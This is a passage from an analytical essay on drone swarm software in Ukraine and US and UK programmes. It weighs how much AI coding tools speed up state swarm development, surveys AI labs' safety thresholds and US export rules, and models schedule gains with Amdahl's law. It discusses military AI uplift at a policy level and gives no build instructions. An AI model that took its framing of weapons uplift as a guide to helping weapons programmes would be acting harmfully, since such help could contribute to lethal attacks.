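That software comes from Swarmer, a company that works with the Ukrainian army. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that one Ukrainian unit had used the software more than 100 times. It describes a typical deployment in which one drone scouts and two carry bombs. A person picks the target area and orders the strikes, while the drones coordinate which one acts and when. The crew consists of an operator, a planner and a navigator, so this three-drone swarm needs as many people as drones. The saving in labour, which is one of the main reasons to want a swarm, has to come from larger groups.

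The same summary calls such swarms "a battlefield staple" in Ukraine, while RUSI says that nobody has used swarms there on "any meaningful scale". The numbers seem closer to RUSI's view. Swarmer claims more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to RazomUA's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq*, but several drones may not have cooperated on each of them. The company lost $8.5 million in 2025 on revenue of only $310,000. That revenue is oddly low for a product that an army has adopted widely, though a wartime supplier may charge very little. Swarmer presents the data from those missions as its main argument to investors, and if that is right, its most valuable asset is something a language model could not have produced.

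In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026), Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian military expert, says that Russia is introducing swarm technology that lets drones change their routes in flight. This would count as swarming if the drones reroute in response to reports from other drones, which is much harder than a single drone avoiding an obstacle.

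Auterion, a drone software company, has tested its Nemyx software with somewhat larger groups. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that it ran 20 small quadcopters in a military exercise in Hawaii in November 2025 and ten drones in a demonstration in Munich the next month. According to Auterion (2025), human operators guided the Munich group, which mixed two types of aircraft from different manufacturers. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* reports that a single operator commanded three armed drones at a military range in Florida on 13 January 2026. The groups got smaller as the tests came closer to combat, but safety rules and the price of live munitions could explain that just as well as a fault in the software.

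In the late 2010s the British government gave £2.5 million to a consortium led by Blue Bear Systems Research to develop a swarm of around 20 drones (announced in *£2.5-million injection for drone swarms*). The work took 18 months, according to Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, and ended in early 2021 with a flight of 20 drones.

Applied Intuition UK won a contract in February 2026 for the first phase of a programme called Software Defined Swarms. On 28 April its consortium flew eight quadcopters in Wales, fewer than had flown five years earlier. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports that a human pilot stood by for each quadcopter as a safety requirement. A larger type of drone in the scenario didn't fly because the distances were too short.

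The earlier flight ended a research project, while the new system went to soldiers, who had completed eight weeks of experiments with it by September, so it would be unfair to conclude that Britain went backwards. Dstl says the programme drew on more than a decade of its own research, and that Blue Bear, now part of Saab, supplied a second version for the Army to compare. Still, a capable state had worked for more than a decade to produce a test bed of eight drones, and most of that time can't have been spent writing code.

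Shield AI's Hivemind is AI software that flies an aircraft and coordinates it with others. In May 2026 the Pentagon chose it for LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, said the selection reflected about two years of work with a Pentagon research office (Newdick 2026, *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*). He wanted flight tests to begin in July, ahead of an autumn demonstration of a swarm with one operator.

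The Pentagon was more guarded, with an official saying only that it had taken "the initial step to integrate and assess Hivemind on LUCAS", according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy*. Neither the Pentagon nor Shield AI seems to have published a result by mid-November. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Hivemind flew several of the US Air Force's much larger uncrewed combat aircraft in formation on 26 October, a first for that programme. Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part, according to UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time*.

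An executive at the defence contractor L3Harris made the boldest claim, telling Munoz that the company's AMORPHOUS software is meant to let one operator control drones "into the thousands" (*L3Harris' AMORPHOUS software targets drone swarm C2 capability*). The company was still developing the software at the time.

| Software | Most drones reported in one group | What the developer says about scale |
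|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | 25 in tests, usually 3 in combat | Designed for up to 690 |
| Nemyx | 22, shown to the US Marines | "Scales significantly beyond current tests" |
| Applied Intuition UK's swarm | 8 | There should be no limit |
| Hivemind on LUCAS | No figure given | One operator will direct a swarm |
| AMORPHOUS | No figure given | Thousands under one operator |

Auterion's chief executive gave the figure of 22 in an interview with Resilience Media. Everything in the right-hand column comes from a company with a commercial interest.

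The gap between the columns is wider than it looks because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of drones. A group of $n$ drones has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and any pair could collide or interfere with each other's signals. Three drones make 3 pairs, 25 make 300, and 690 make 237,705. A drone deals mainly with its near neighbours, so the difficulty grows more slowly than the number of pairs. But a developer still learns little about 690 drones from a test with 25, and can only find out more by building and flying many more drones or by trusting a simulator.

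### What went wrong in Replicator

The Pentagon announced its Replicator initiative in 2023, a plan to counter China by fielding large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, picked Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to write prototype software for coordinating hundreds or thousands of machines. The main problem was neither money nor a lack of established software suppliers. Defense One (2024) reports that Aditi Kumar, a deputy director of the unit, considered the software as important as the hardware. She named the short time available for testing as another challenge.

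The publicly known failures have a mix of causes. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, lists several from a Wall Street Journal investigation: an uncrewed boat lost its steering and drifted, technical problems delayed the launch of an Anduril drone, and target-recognition software on uncrewed boats failed during a military drill. The Pentagon also bought one reconnaissance boat before discovering that it lacked the range for the Pacific, a failure to check a requirement that had little to do with software or electronics. DroneXL calls software integration a major hurdle.

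An article in Responsible Statecraft describes two incidents from the summer of 2025. Autonomous boats collided off California because of a software glitch, and the Defense Innovation Unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. In Alaska, prototype drones often failed to launch, missed their targets or crashed.

This record supports the sceptics less than they might expect, because at least two of the failures were software faults and integration is also largely software work. Sceptics who believe that code is the easy part have to explain why experienced contractors kept getting it wrong. They can reply that these companies had plenty of money and professional programmers to write the code, but lacked a way to find the faults before two boats collided at sea.

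Outsiders can't tell whether this view is right, because the Pentagon has published little. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* notes that some members of Congress had trouble getting information, and that Congress could ask GAO to review the programme. There seems to be no public audit of Replicator. *Move Fast and Scale* is a history by Kathleen Hicks, who launched the programme as deputy defence secretary, and her speechwriter, Sherman. It is useful on the programme's aims but is an insiders' account.

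In 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes, which are much bigger projects than a drone swarm, would take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. It also described weapons as more dependent on software than ever. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found the Pentagon still struggling to deliver technology quickly when coding agents were already in wide use. This is weak evidence that such tools haven't fixed the delays in big programmes, because most of the programmes began years earlier and it is unclear how many of their engineers were allowed to use a coding agent on secret work.

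### Whether software is waiting for hardware

A swarm needs both radios and working code to fly, and the need for radios doesn't show that working code is easy to get. To argue from the need for hardware and testing that a model adds little, a sceptic has to show that the software is usually finished before everything else.

LUCAS fits that claim poorly, because the drones were ready before the software to coordinate them. Newdick reports that American forces fired a large number of them at Iran from 28 February 2026, at a cost of around $35,000 each. The airframes worked, and some carried satellite terminals. The Pentagon chose Hivemind to coordinate the drones nearly three months later.

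Nemyx, Auterion's swarm software, may be a similar case. DroneXL (2025) reported that in late 2025 Auterion was shipping more than 33,000 of its onboard computers to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract, and that all of them could take the software as an upgrade. If so, tens of thousands of drones could have the necessary computer before Auterion had reported a Nemyx swarm of more than about two dozen. The upgrade is worthless without those computers, as a sceptic would point out, but once drones have them, the next improvement has to come from something else.

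The sharpest objection to this view comes from people who think the Pentagon has bought too much hardware. In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, Bates and Quick (2025) say they interviewed at least a hundred experts and found no true swarm anywhere. They blame the lack of a software layer that would make drones a distributed system, meaning a set of computers that keep a shared picture and go on making joint decisions when some fail or messages get lost. Large data centres depend on such systems, but Bates and Quick think drones need a version that works over short-range radio without a connection to a distant server.

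Bates and Quick disagree with the sceptics about radio links. All 25 of the US Army officers and civilian officials they interviewed blamed a lack of bandwidth for the missing shared picture. Bates and Quick think this diagnosis is wrong, because more bandwidth would only connect each drone to a remote server, and the group still couldn't agree on anything by itself. Bates runs a start-up that licenses software of this kind, so she has an interest in the answer. The technical distinction still holds, because in the averaging example a faster one-way link would only have taken the three drones to the wrong height sooner.

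If Bates and Quick are right, a general-purpose model might help more than either camp expects. Textbooks and open code on distributed systems are plentiful, but robotics engineers often find the subject counterintuitive, so a model could help them apply it. This help has a limit, because drones, unlike data-centre computers, don't sit still or share fast cables. Bates and Quick call research on local, cloud-independent systems "shockingly underdeveloped", so a model has had less to learn from on the part that drones need most. Their argument that AI can't create a swarm is about AI on board the drones, so it has no bearing on whether a coding agent can help write the missing layer.

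Engineers deal with some of the problems on the sceptics' list through software. RUSI says that people once dismissed launching many drones from uncrewed vehicles as too difficult because the signals would interfere with one another, and that better software for communication and signal management changed this. The common language that the British Army wanted between three nations' swarms consists of agreed message formats and the programs that translate them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute described a hardware problem when he told a congressional committee that American industry would probably struggle to produce thousands of useful uncrewed systems quickly. But he also urged the Pentagon to integrate such systems into its main forces, and said that machines now do much of that integration by communicating directly with one another.

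Other items are not software, and no model will change them. A factory has to build the drones, a test range has to be available, and combat data has to be collected in combat. There is also evidence that hardware can be developed faster than the sceptics assume. One American company built a prototype bomber drone in two and a half weeks for a Pentagon competition in November 2026, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. A prototype is a long way from 60,000 identical aircraft, just as a first draft of the code is a long way from finished software.

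The companies mainly sell software, so they gain if buyers believe that software is the scarce part and lose if buyers believe that a coding agent could write it. Guy Hennings Haahr of Applied Intuition UK told Janes that drone autonomy software "takes time, specialist engineering expertise, and extensive development effort". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his firm's competitors all seem to agree, and governments keep paying them. Tseng said that Hivemind makes up about $1,000 of the price of an $8,000 attack drone in Ukraine. Since that figure reflects what a buyer will pay for one copy, it is little guide to how many engineers it took to develop the software.

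Tseng also said that his company needed eight weeks to put its AI pilot into one of Ukraine's attack drones. The British consortium flew its eight quadcopters about eleven weeks after its contract. Both started with mature software and existing aircraft. Work that takes years the first time can take weeks on the next aircraft, and much of what remains is adapting interfaces, checking sensor data and writing tests, which coding agents do fairly well. A state programme that starts with nothing would first have to do the initial work that takes years.

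The sceptical view holds up only as a narrower claim about how engineers find faults. Someone presumably reviewed the code that made two boats collide, but the fault still appeared on the water. A model might have caught it in review, and could probably have helped to fix it in an afternoon once the logs were available, but nobody has published enough about the glitch to say. As long as a programme discovers its worst mistakes in the field, though, it can't go faster than its field tests, however quickly it writes code between them. Hennings Haahr's answer is simulation, which he says lets engineers run thousands of trials faster than real time and reserve expensive days on the range for testing the behaviour of the whole group. If that works, a model that speeds up the simulated trials would also cut the days wasted on the range.

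Another weakness in the sceptics' history is that capable coding agents were new or did not exist for nearly all of the period it covers. The Perdix flight was in 2016, Britain's 20 drones flew around the start of 2021, and the Replicator failures came to light by the autumn of 2025. The slow progress of those years is good evidence that public flocking rules are not enough to build a swarm, but it can't show how much a 2026 model adds, because almost none of those teams had one.

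## What would count as meaningful to a state programme

People who call a model's help to a swarm programme "meaningful" or "small" often apply different standards, so even a full record of what a 2026 model contributed might not settle the dispute. Tom's Hardware concluded from signs of progress alone that Claude Code had helped the Russian project. RUSI's remark that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale is about their use in war, so both could be right about the same team.

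At least four standards for meaningful help seem to be in use, usually without a name. Help could count if it saves a programme time or money, gives it a capability it couldn't otherwise reach, or lets programmes start that otherwise would not have. Or it might count only if it changes the military balance after rivals and defenders have used the same models.

### Two states and four standards

In a hypothetical example, one state employs 200 swarm engineers and expects to have a swarm in service in 36 months. With a general-purpose language model, it expects to need 33. Another state has five engineers who had never got a swarm simulation to work, but who get their first one running with the same model.

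| Standard | State with 200 engineers | State with five engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Time or cost saved | Yes, three months | Unclear, because nobody knows how long the five would have needed |
| New capability | No, unless it needs the swarm before the original date | Yes, if no other route was open |
| More programmes | No, its programme already exists | Yes, if the government then pays for real development |
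| Military balance | Only if its rivals save less | Not yet, because nobody can fight with a simulation |

The saving looks larger or smaller depending on the unit. Three months for 200 people is only 8% of the schedule, but it is also 50 engineer-years, which would take the smaller state's five-person team a decade. For that team, the saving is how much earlier it succeeded than it would have without the model. If it would never have succeeded alone, the saving is undefined, so time saved cannot measure the model's effect in the case where the model made the most difference.

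A claim that a model gave a state a new capability needs a deadline and a list of alternatives, since a state can acquire most capabilities eventually. The five engineers might have hired a consultant, found a better free simulator or waited for the next open-weight model. If any of these would have worked six months later, the model they used saved them six months. Saved time can amount to a new capability if it lets a state meet a deadline. For example, if a war starts in month 34, the larger state has a swarm that it would otherwise have lacked.

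Counting programmes measures uplift across many states. Suppose twenty governments each have a handful of engineers and will pay for flight tests only after they see a working simulation. Without language models, four of them produce one within five years, and with language models nine do. The uplift is then five programmes, even if most of them later fail in the field. A programme that never flies can still matter, because neighbouring states may arm against it.

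*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) argues partly from the number of groups developing precise weapons. Anthropic expects that number to grow as models relieve the shortage of people who can write guidance code, although it thinks a lack of materials and manufacturing equipment will hold many groups back for now. It also expects models to increase what states can do when they can't employ enough engineers, a benefit closer to time saved. It did not measure uplift directly for either group.

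The military balance depends on what everyone else does. Let $L$ be the number of months by which a state leads its rival, $s$ the months that it saves with a model and $r$ the months that the rival saves. The new lead is

$$L_{\text{new}} = L + s - r$$

If the larger state leads by six months and both sides save three, it still leads by six. If the rival had a worse shortage of engineers and saves five months, the lead falls to four. The larger state is then worse off than if neither side had used a model, even though it saved three months. Defenders can also use models to write software that detects and tracks drones. Anthropic notes that frontier models can favour defenders in cybersecurity, but says it is an open question how to make that true of physical security.

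Time saved is a weak standard, since almost any useful tool meets it. A defence ministry cares most about the military balance, but an AI company can't estimate that from its own records, because it would have to know how far along each side already was. A rule that a company could apply to its own models would probably have to use one of the other two standards.

### What the laboratories' thresholds cover

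Several AI companies publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". It applied only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model's help with drone swarms or any other conventional weapon could not have triggered it.

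Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect from 8 July, has no named replacement for it. The nearest equivalent is a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and doesn't mention states. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such a weapon, so that a well-resourced team could do without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes.

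The new wording also raises the standard. "Substantially uplift" could have covered help that only made a programme faster, while the 2026 threshold requires something close to a new capability. Help with swarm software would be unlikely to meet a similar test. Engineers who can write it are scarce, but there are probably more than a few hundred in the world, and sceptics would deny that expertise is the main barrier.

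Another threshold in the 2026 policy does mention weapons development, along with robotics and energy. It covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. That sounds like the military-balance standard, but Anthropic currently evaluates only research on AI itself, which it finds easier to assess. It would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Writing a complete swarm control system in an afternoon would not by itself put a model over the threshold.

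In July Anthropic also decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research while something else slows it down, leaving the overall pace constant. This makes sense for a company watching for runaway AI progress, but it would be a poor test for weapons. If sanctions cut a swarm programme's pace by a third and a model made up the loss, the programme would move no faster than before, but the uplift from the model would still be large.

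OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no category for conventional weapons. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It keeps a separate list of areas for further research, which includes nuclear and radiological weapons. It tracks a capability only if five things are true:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Evaluations can measure the capability.
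- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about as described with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

The path to harm is plausible and deaths are immediate, so a swarm weapon would easily pass some of these tests. Measurement is harder, because Anthropic's simulated flight tests use a single quadcopter and so can't test coordination. Severity looks like the main obstacle for swarms of the size used in combat so far. The two states in the example differ on the "net new" test. The larger one could have built a swarm with the tools of 2021, when a British consortium flew 20 drones together. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if it was out of reach for that actor or at that cost, so a swarm might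 count as new for the state with five engineers.

OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, the measured uplift grows every year even when a new model adds little to its predecessor, so they are of little use for deciding whether to withhold a particular model.

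Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also takes competing models into account. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind considers the extra risk from releasing its own probably low. Anthropic's policy allows a similar argument, but its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the argument plays a major role in a decision. Neither company's weapons thresholds cover conventional arms. Google DeepMind's framework covers CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from AI research and misalignment.

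Severity can't fully explain this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a much lower bar. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. An attack by an armed swarm could plausibly kill that many people. Yet its categories are cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with nothing on conventional weapons.

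OpenAI's categories may change. The company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. However, the reasons OpenAI gave concerned cybersecurity and its own models' behaviour.

### How American export law defines swarming

The US government has a written definition of swarming for weapons purposes in the US Munitions List, which names military items whose export generally needs State Department approval. Category VIII(h)(12), as published in the online federal regulations (eCFR), covers flight control and vehicle management systems for drones "with swarming capability". Such drones interact without human input to avoid collisions and fly in formation, and they adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment". If they are armed, coordinating their targeting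 also counts. The system gets an extra missile technology designation if it is for an uncrewed aircraft or missile with a range of 300 km or more.

This definition excludes light shows, but it does not require a weapon. A search-and-rescue swarm that holds formation and replans its route when the wind changes could arguably fit. A neighbouring entry on aircraft developed with Pentagon money exempts projects meant for both civil and military use, but the exemption doesn't cover items listed elsewhere, which include swarming control systems.

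Besides finished systems, the category covers "technical data" directly related to them, which is broadly the information someone needs to design, build or operate a listed item. It excludes information in the public domain and engineering principles that universities commonly teach. Anyone can therefore share the averaging rule, but code for a particular military swarm may be restricted.

Whether a chatbot's answer can be technical data is still debated. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of the Munitions List. It worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department which items the rules cover. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled. The article also argues that a detailed design for a missile guidance system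 is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document.

That finding is the testers' judgement, and an official might disagree, for instance because the information was already public. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a legal commentary, lists other recurring questions, including whether a model is itself a defence article and whether training data is technical data. No public ruling by the State Department or a court seems to have applied the swarming entry to a model's output.

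Even a clear ruling would not measure uplift. The State Department lists an item if it gives a critical military or intelligence advantage. This test resembles the military-balance standard, but it concerns the item rather than what a model added. Controlled swarm code stays controlled even if the recipient could have written it in a week. A model could also save a programme a year by explaining textbook material, and none of its answers would be controlled.

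### Whether conventional weapons need a threshold

A threshold for conventional weapons would fill a gap. The groups that Anthropic caught in Russia and Yemen were building drones and missiles, which none of the laboratories' weapons thresholds covers. Such projects fall under usage policies, under which the company bans customers it catches breaking the rules. A threshold would also require the company to test whether the model can help build such weapons and to decide on safeguards, including protection against theft of the model. Anthropic already runs tests of guidance software in simulation, but its scaling policy doesn't tie any score to a particular action.

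Opponents can reply that a drone kills far fewer people than a pandemic. OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic recommends that, at the threshold for automated research, a developer's security should withstand even well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states. That expense would be hard to justify for code that keeps a dozen quadcopters from colliding.

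Harm from conventional weapons accumulates. Suppose a model helps ten programmes, each of which causes 200 additional deaths in a year, with no more than 20 in any attack. The total is 2,000 deaths, which OpenAI would call severe harm, yet no single incident comes near 50 deaths. A threshold for this kind of harm could also require lighter safeguards. Google DeepMind introduced a lower tier in April 2026 for significant risks that fall short of its critical levels, and Anthropic says earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible for automated research.

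A more awkward problem is that armed forces may lawfully own drone swarms, and Ukraine uses them to defend itself. A threshold for help to "state programmes" would treat Ukrainian and Russian engineers alike. Biological and chemical weapons don't raise this problem because treaties ban them, so a company can refuse to help develop them without asking which government is behind the request.

Anthropic isn't neutral between governments. In its paper on weapons tests, it quotes its chief executive's warning about a model trained in secret and given to China's army for use in drones, and urges democracies to protect their advantage in chips. Its concern is partly who gets the capability, which a test score doesn't measure.

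A company could separate the test from the decision about who gets access. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its filters for chemical and biological risks, and export licences work on a similar principle. Doing the same for drone software would mean a private company choosing which armies to trust. Governments normally make that choice and might not let a company make it for them.

The overlap with civil robotics is probably the hardest objection to answer. A test of swarm coordination could not separate weapons work from a rescue project any better than a filter can, so models would pass it by getting better at civil robotics. Once every leading model had passed, the threshold would no longer distinguish a dangerous release from an ordinary one. Anthropic concedes that this overlap will make its new weapons filters imperfect, and argues that it is better to start with something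 and improve it. That is a good argument for a filter, which a company can adjust every week, but a weaker one for a threshold that is supposed to trigger expensive commitments.

If a company did want a threshold for swarms, it would be better to base it on new capability than on time saved. The threshold might apply when a model enables a small team with no swarm experience to get from a written requirement to a group of drones that fly together outdoors and carry on after losing some of the group. The larger state's three months would not count, and neither would the smaller state's first simulation.

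## How much faster a programme gets when its coding gets faster

The larger state's three-month saving was an assumption. In a real programme, the saving depends mostly on what share of the schedule goes into coding and simulation, and on how much a model speeds up that work. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the same argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. Some steps of a calculation have to run one after another, so extra processors speed up only the rest. His arithmetic, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to any process in which only one part gets faster.

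### Amdahl's law on a 36-month schedule

Suppose that coding and simulation take up a share $f$ of the schedule, and that a model makes this work $k$ times faster. The remaining share, $1-f$, takes as long as before. The whole programme then runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If a programme takes 36 months and $f$ is 0.3, coding and simulation take 10.8 months and everything else takes 25.2. A model that doubles the speed of the software work saves 5.4 months. A model that makes it ten times faster saves only 4.3 months more, and no speed-up in the software work can shorten the programme to less than 25.2 months.

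| Share of the schedule in coding and simulation | Months at k = 2 | Months at k = 10 | Months if the code were instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30.6 | 26.3 | 25.2 |
| 0.6 | 25.2 | 16.6 | 14.4 |

A model that doubles coding speed shortens the second programme as much as instant coding would shorten the first. People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether it matters, because they assume different values of $f$. The sceptics' list of radios, parts and test flights is in effect an argument that $f$ is small. But saving three months requires a $k$ of only about 1.4 if $f$ is 0.3, and less than 1.2 if $f$ is 0.6.

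Both values of $f$ are assumptions. To measure $f$, an analyst would need a programme's detailed schedule, because $f$ includes only software work that holds up the rest of the programme. A total duration, such as the 18 months of Britain's 20-drone project, is not enough, and a budget could mislead. If ten programmers write code while the programme waits for a delivery of radios, the budget includes their salaries, but faster coding would not make the first flight happen sooner.

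The share $f$ also depends on where a programme starts. A team that buys finished drones and adapts existing software may have a high $f$, because most of its remaining work is software. A state that has to design an airframe and set up a factory has a lower $f$, even if it writes far more code.

### Where the formula misleads

Amdahl's law treats the stages as if they ran one after another, but in practice they overlap. Suppose a team spends 12 months on code while a factory takes 15 months to build the drones, and six months of flight tests follow. The programme takes 21 months. Doubling the coding speed saves no time, because the tests still can't start until the drones are built. If the code took 20 months instead of 12, the programme would take 26 months, and doubling the coding speed would cut that to 21, a saving of five months rather than the ten given by the formula.

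The formula can also understate the gain, because better software work may shorten other stages. Suppose that flight tests take up 12 of the 25.2 months of other work in the programme with $f$ at 0.3 and $k$ at 2. If better simulation let the team skip a third of them, the total would fall from 30.6 months to 26.6, almost as low as if the model made coding ten times faster. The number of flights a simulator can replace depends on the simulation gap.

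The law also assumes that the team would have finished the software without a model, which the smaller state's five engineers might never have done. It assumes, too, that the amount of work stays the same. A team that uses its faster coding to try more designs might build a better swarm but still finish in month 36, as planned.

### Pull requests and releases

One software company's records are unusually detailed for estimating $k$. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers submit code as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code that colleagues can review before they go in. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the developers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 a month in early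 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

AI accounts for only part of that rise, because other things at the company changed over the same months. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they took up AI tools, compared with coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% as soon as developers started using the tools, and the rest of the gain built up as they used them more. AI may not have caused all of this later gain, because being productive also leads developers to use AI more.

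The estimated average gain from adoption ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest estimates are not statistically significant by the usual standard. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The researchers think their result is closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company put no limit on spending and had many new projects. Its monthly bill for Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

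Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, the gain shrank at almost every step towards a finished product. Lines of code rose about 17-fold, commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

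Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At zero, extra code would be worthless without a matching amount of human work, so 0.25 means the code can replace only a little of that work. In their model, as in Amdahl's, unlimited automation of one stage gives only a limited overall gain.

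For a swarm programme, releases are probably a better guide to $k$ than lines of code, because a drone can't fly on code that the team hasn't yet integrated with the rest of the system. But a release can contain a single repair or a year of new features, so a developer might put more into each one without releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in how much people used them, which suggests that the extra releases did not contain a large uncounted gain in value.

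### Timed trials and people's own estimates

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of both studies, which is that developers chose whether to use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran one at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, which puts $k$ at about 0.84.

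The tools in that trial are old. METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial spent 18% less time on tasks when they used AI, and the 47 new recruits spent 4% less. Both margins of error are wide enough that AI may have made no difference.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, partly for the same reason and perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who did other work while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. An outside re-analysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speed-up of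 6% overall and 12% on tasks developers had expected to go much faster with AI. The 12% gain is modest, but the re-analysis can't include tasks that developers never submitted.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They reported a smaller gain in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. METR attributes the difference to people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project, and a swarm team could easily do the same with a map of its simulated drones. Even the lower figures may be too high, since people in the first trial overestimated the effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

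The gap between personal and collective speed is larger at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest unreleased model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. METR thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and called the staff polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

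Amdahl's law could reconcile the two numbers. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and didn't change the rest, the company as a whole would move about twice as fast. But making 83% of the work 2.5 times faster would give the same total, so we can't work out $k$ from the overall pace alone. The comparison is also rough because the staff compared working with AI to working without it, while METR compared the company with earlier years in which it already used some AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

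The next table applies the estimates to the 36-month programme, using each as the value of $k$ for all the coding and simulation. This overstates the effect of some of them.

| Source of the estimate | k | Months if f = 0.3 | Months if f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early-2025 tools | 0.84 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| METR's follow-up, returning developers | 1.22 | 34.1 | 32.1 |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | 1.3 | 33.5 | 31.0 |
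| He and colleagues, main estimate | 1.46 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| Demirer and colleagues, commits | 2.8 | 29.1 | 22.1 |
| METR's survey, self-reported speed | 3 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

The estimates from 1.22 to 1.46 seem the most believable for the period they cover. They would save about two to three and a half months if $f$ is 0.3, and four to seven if it is 0.6. All the data in the table comes from before the summer of 2026, and the models have improved since. Anthropic's staff doubled their estimate in a few months when they moved to a newer model. Their absolute numbers are unreliable, but the increase is plausible. For a programme that starts now, the last two rows may be less far-fetched than they were for the people who supplied the data.

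### The wait for review

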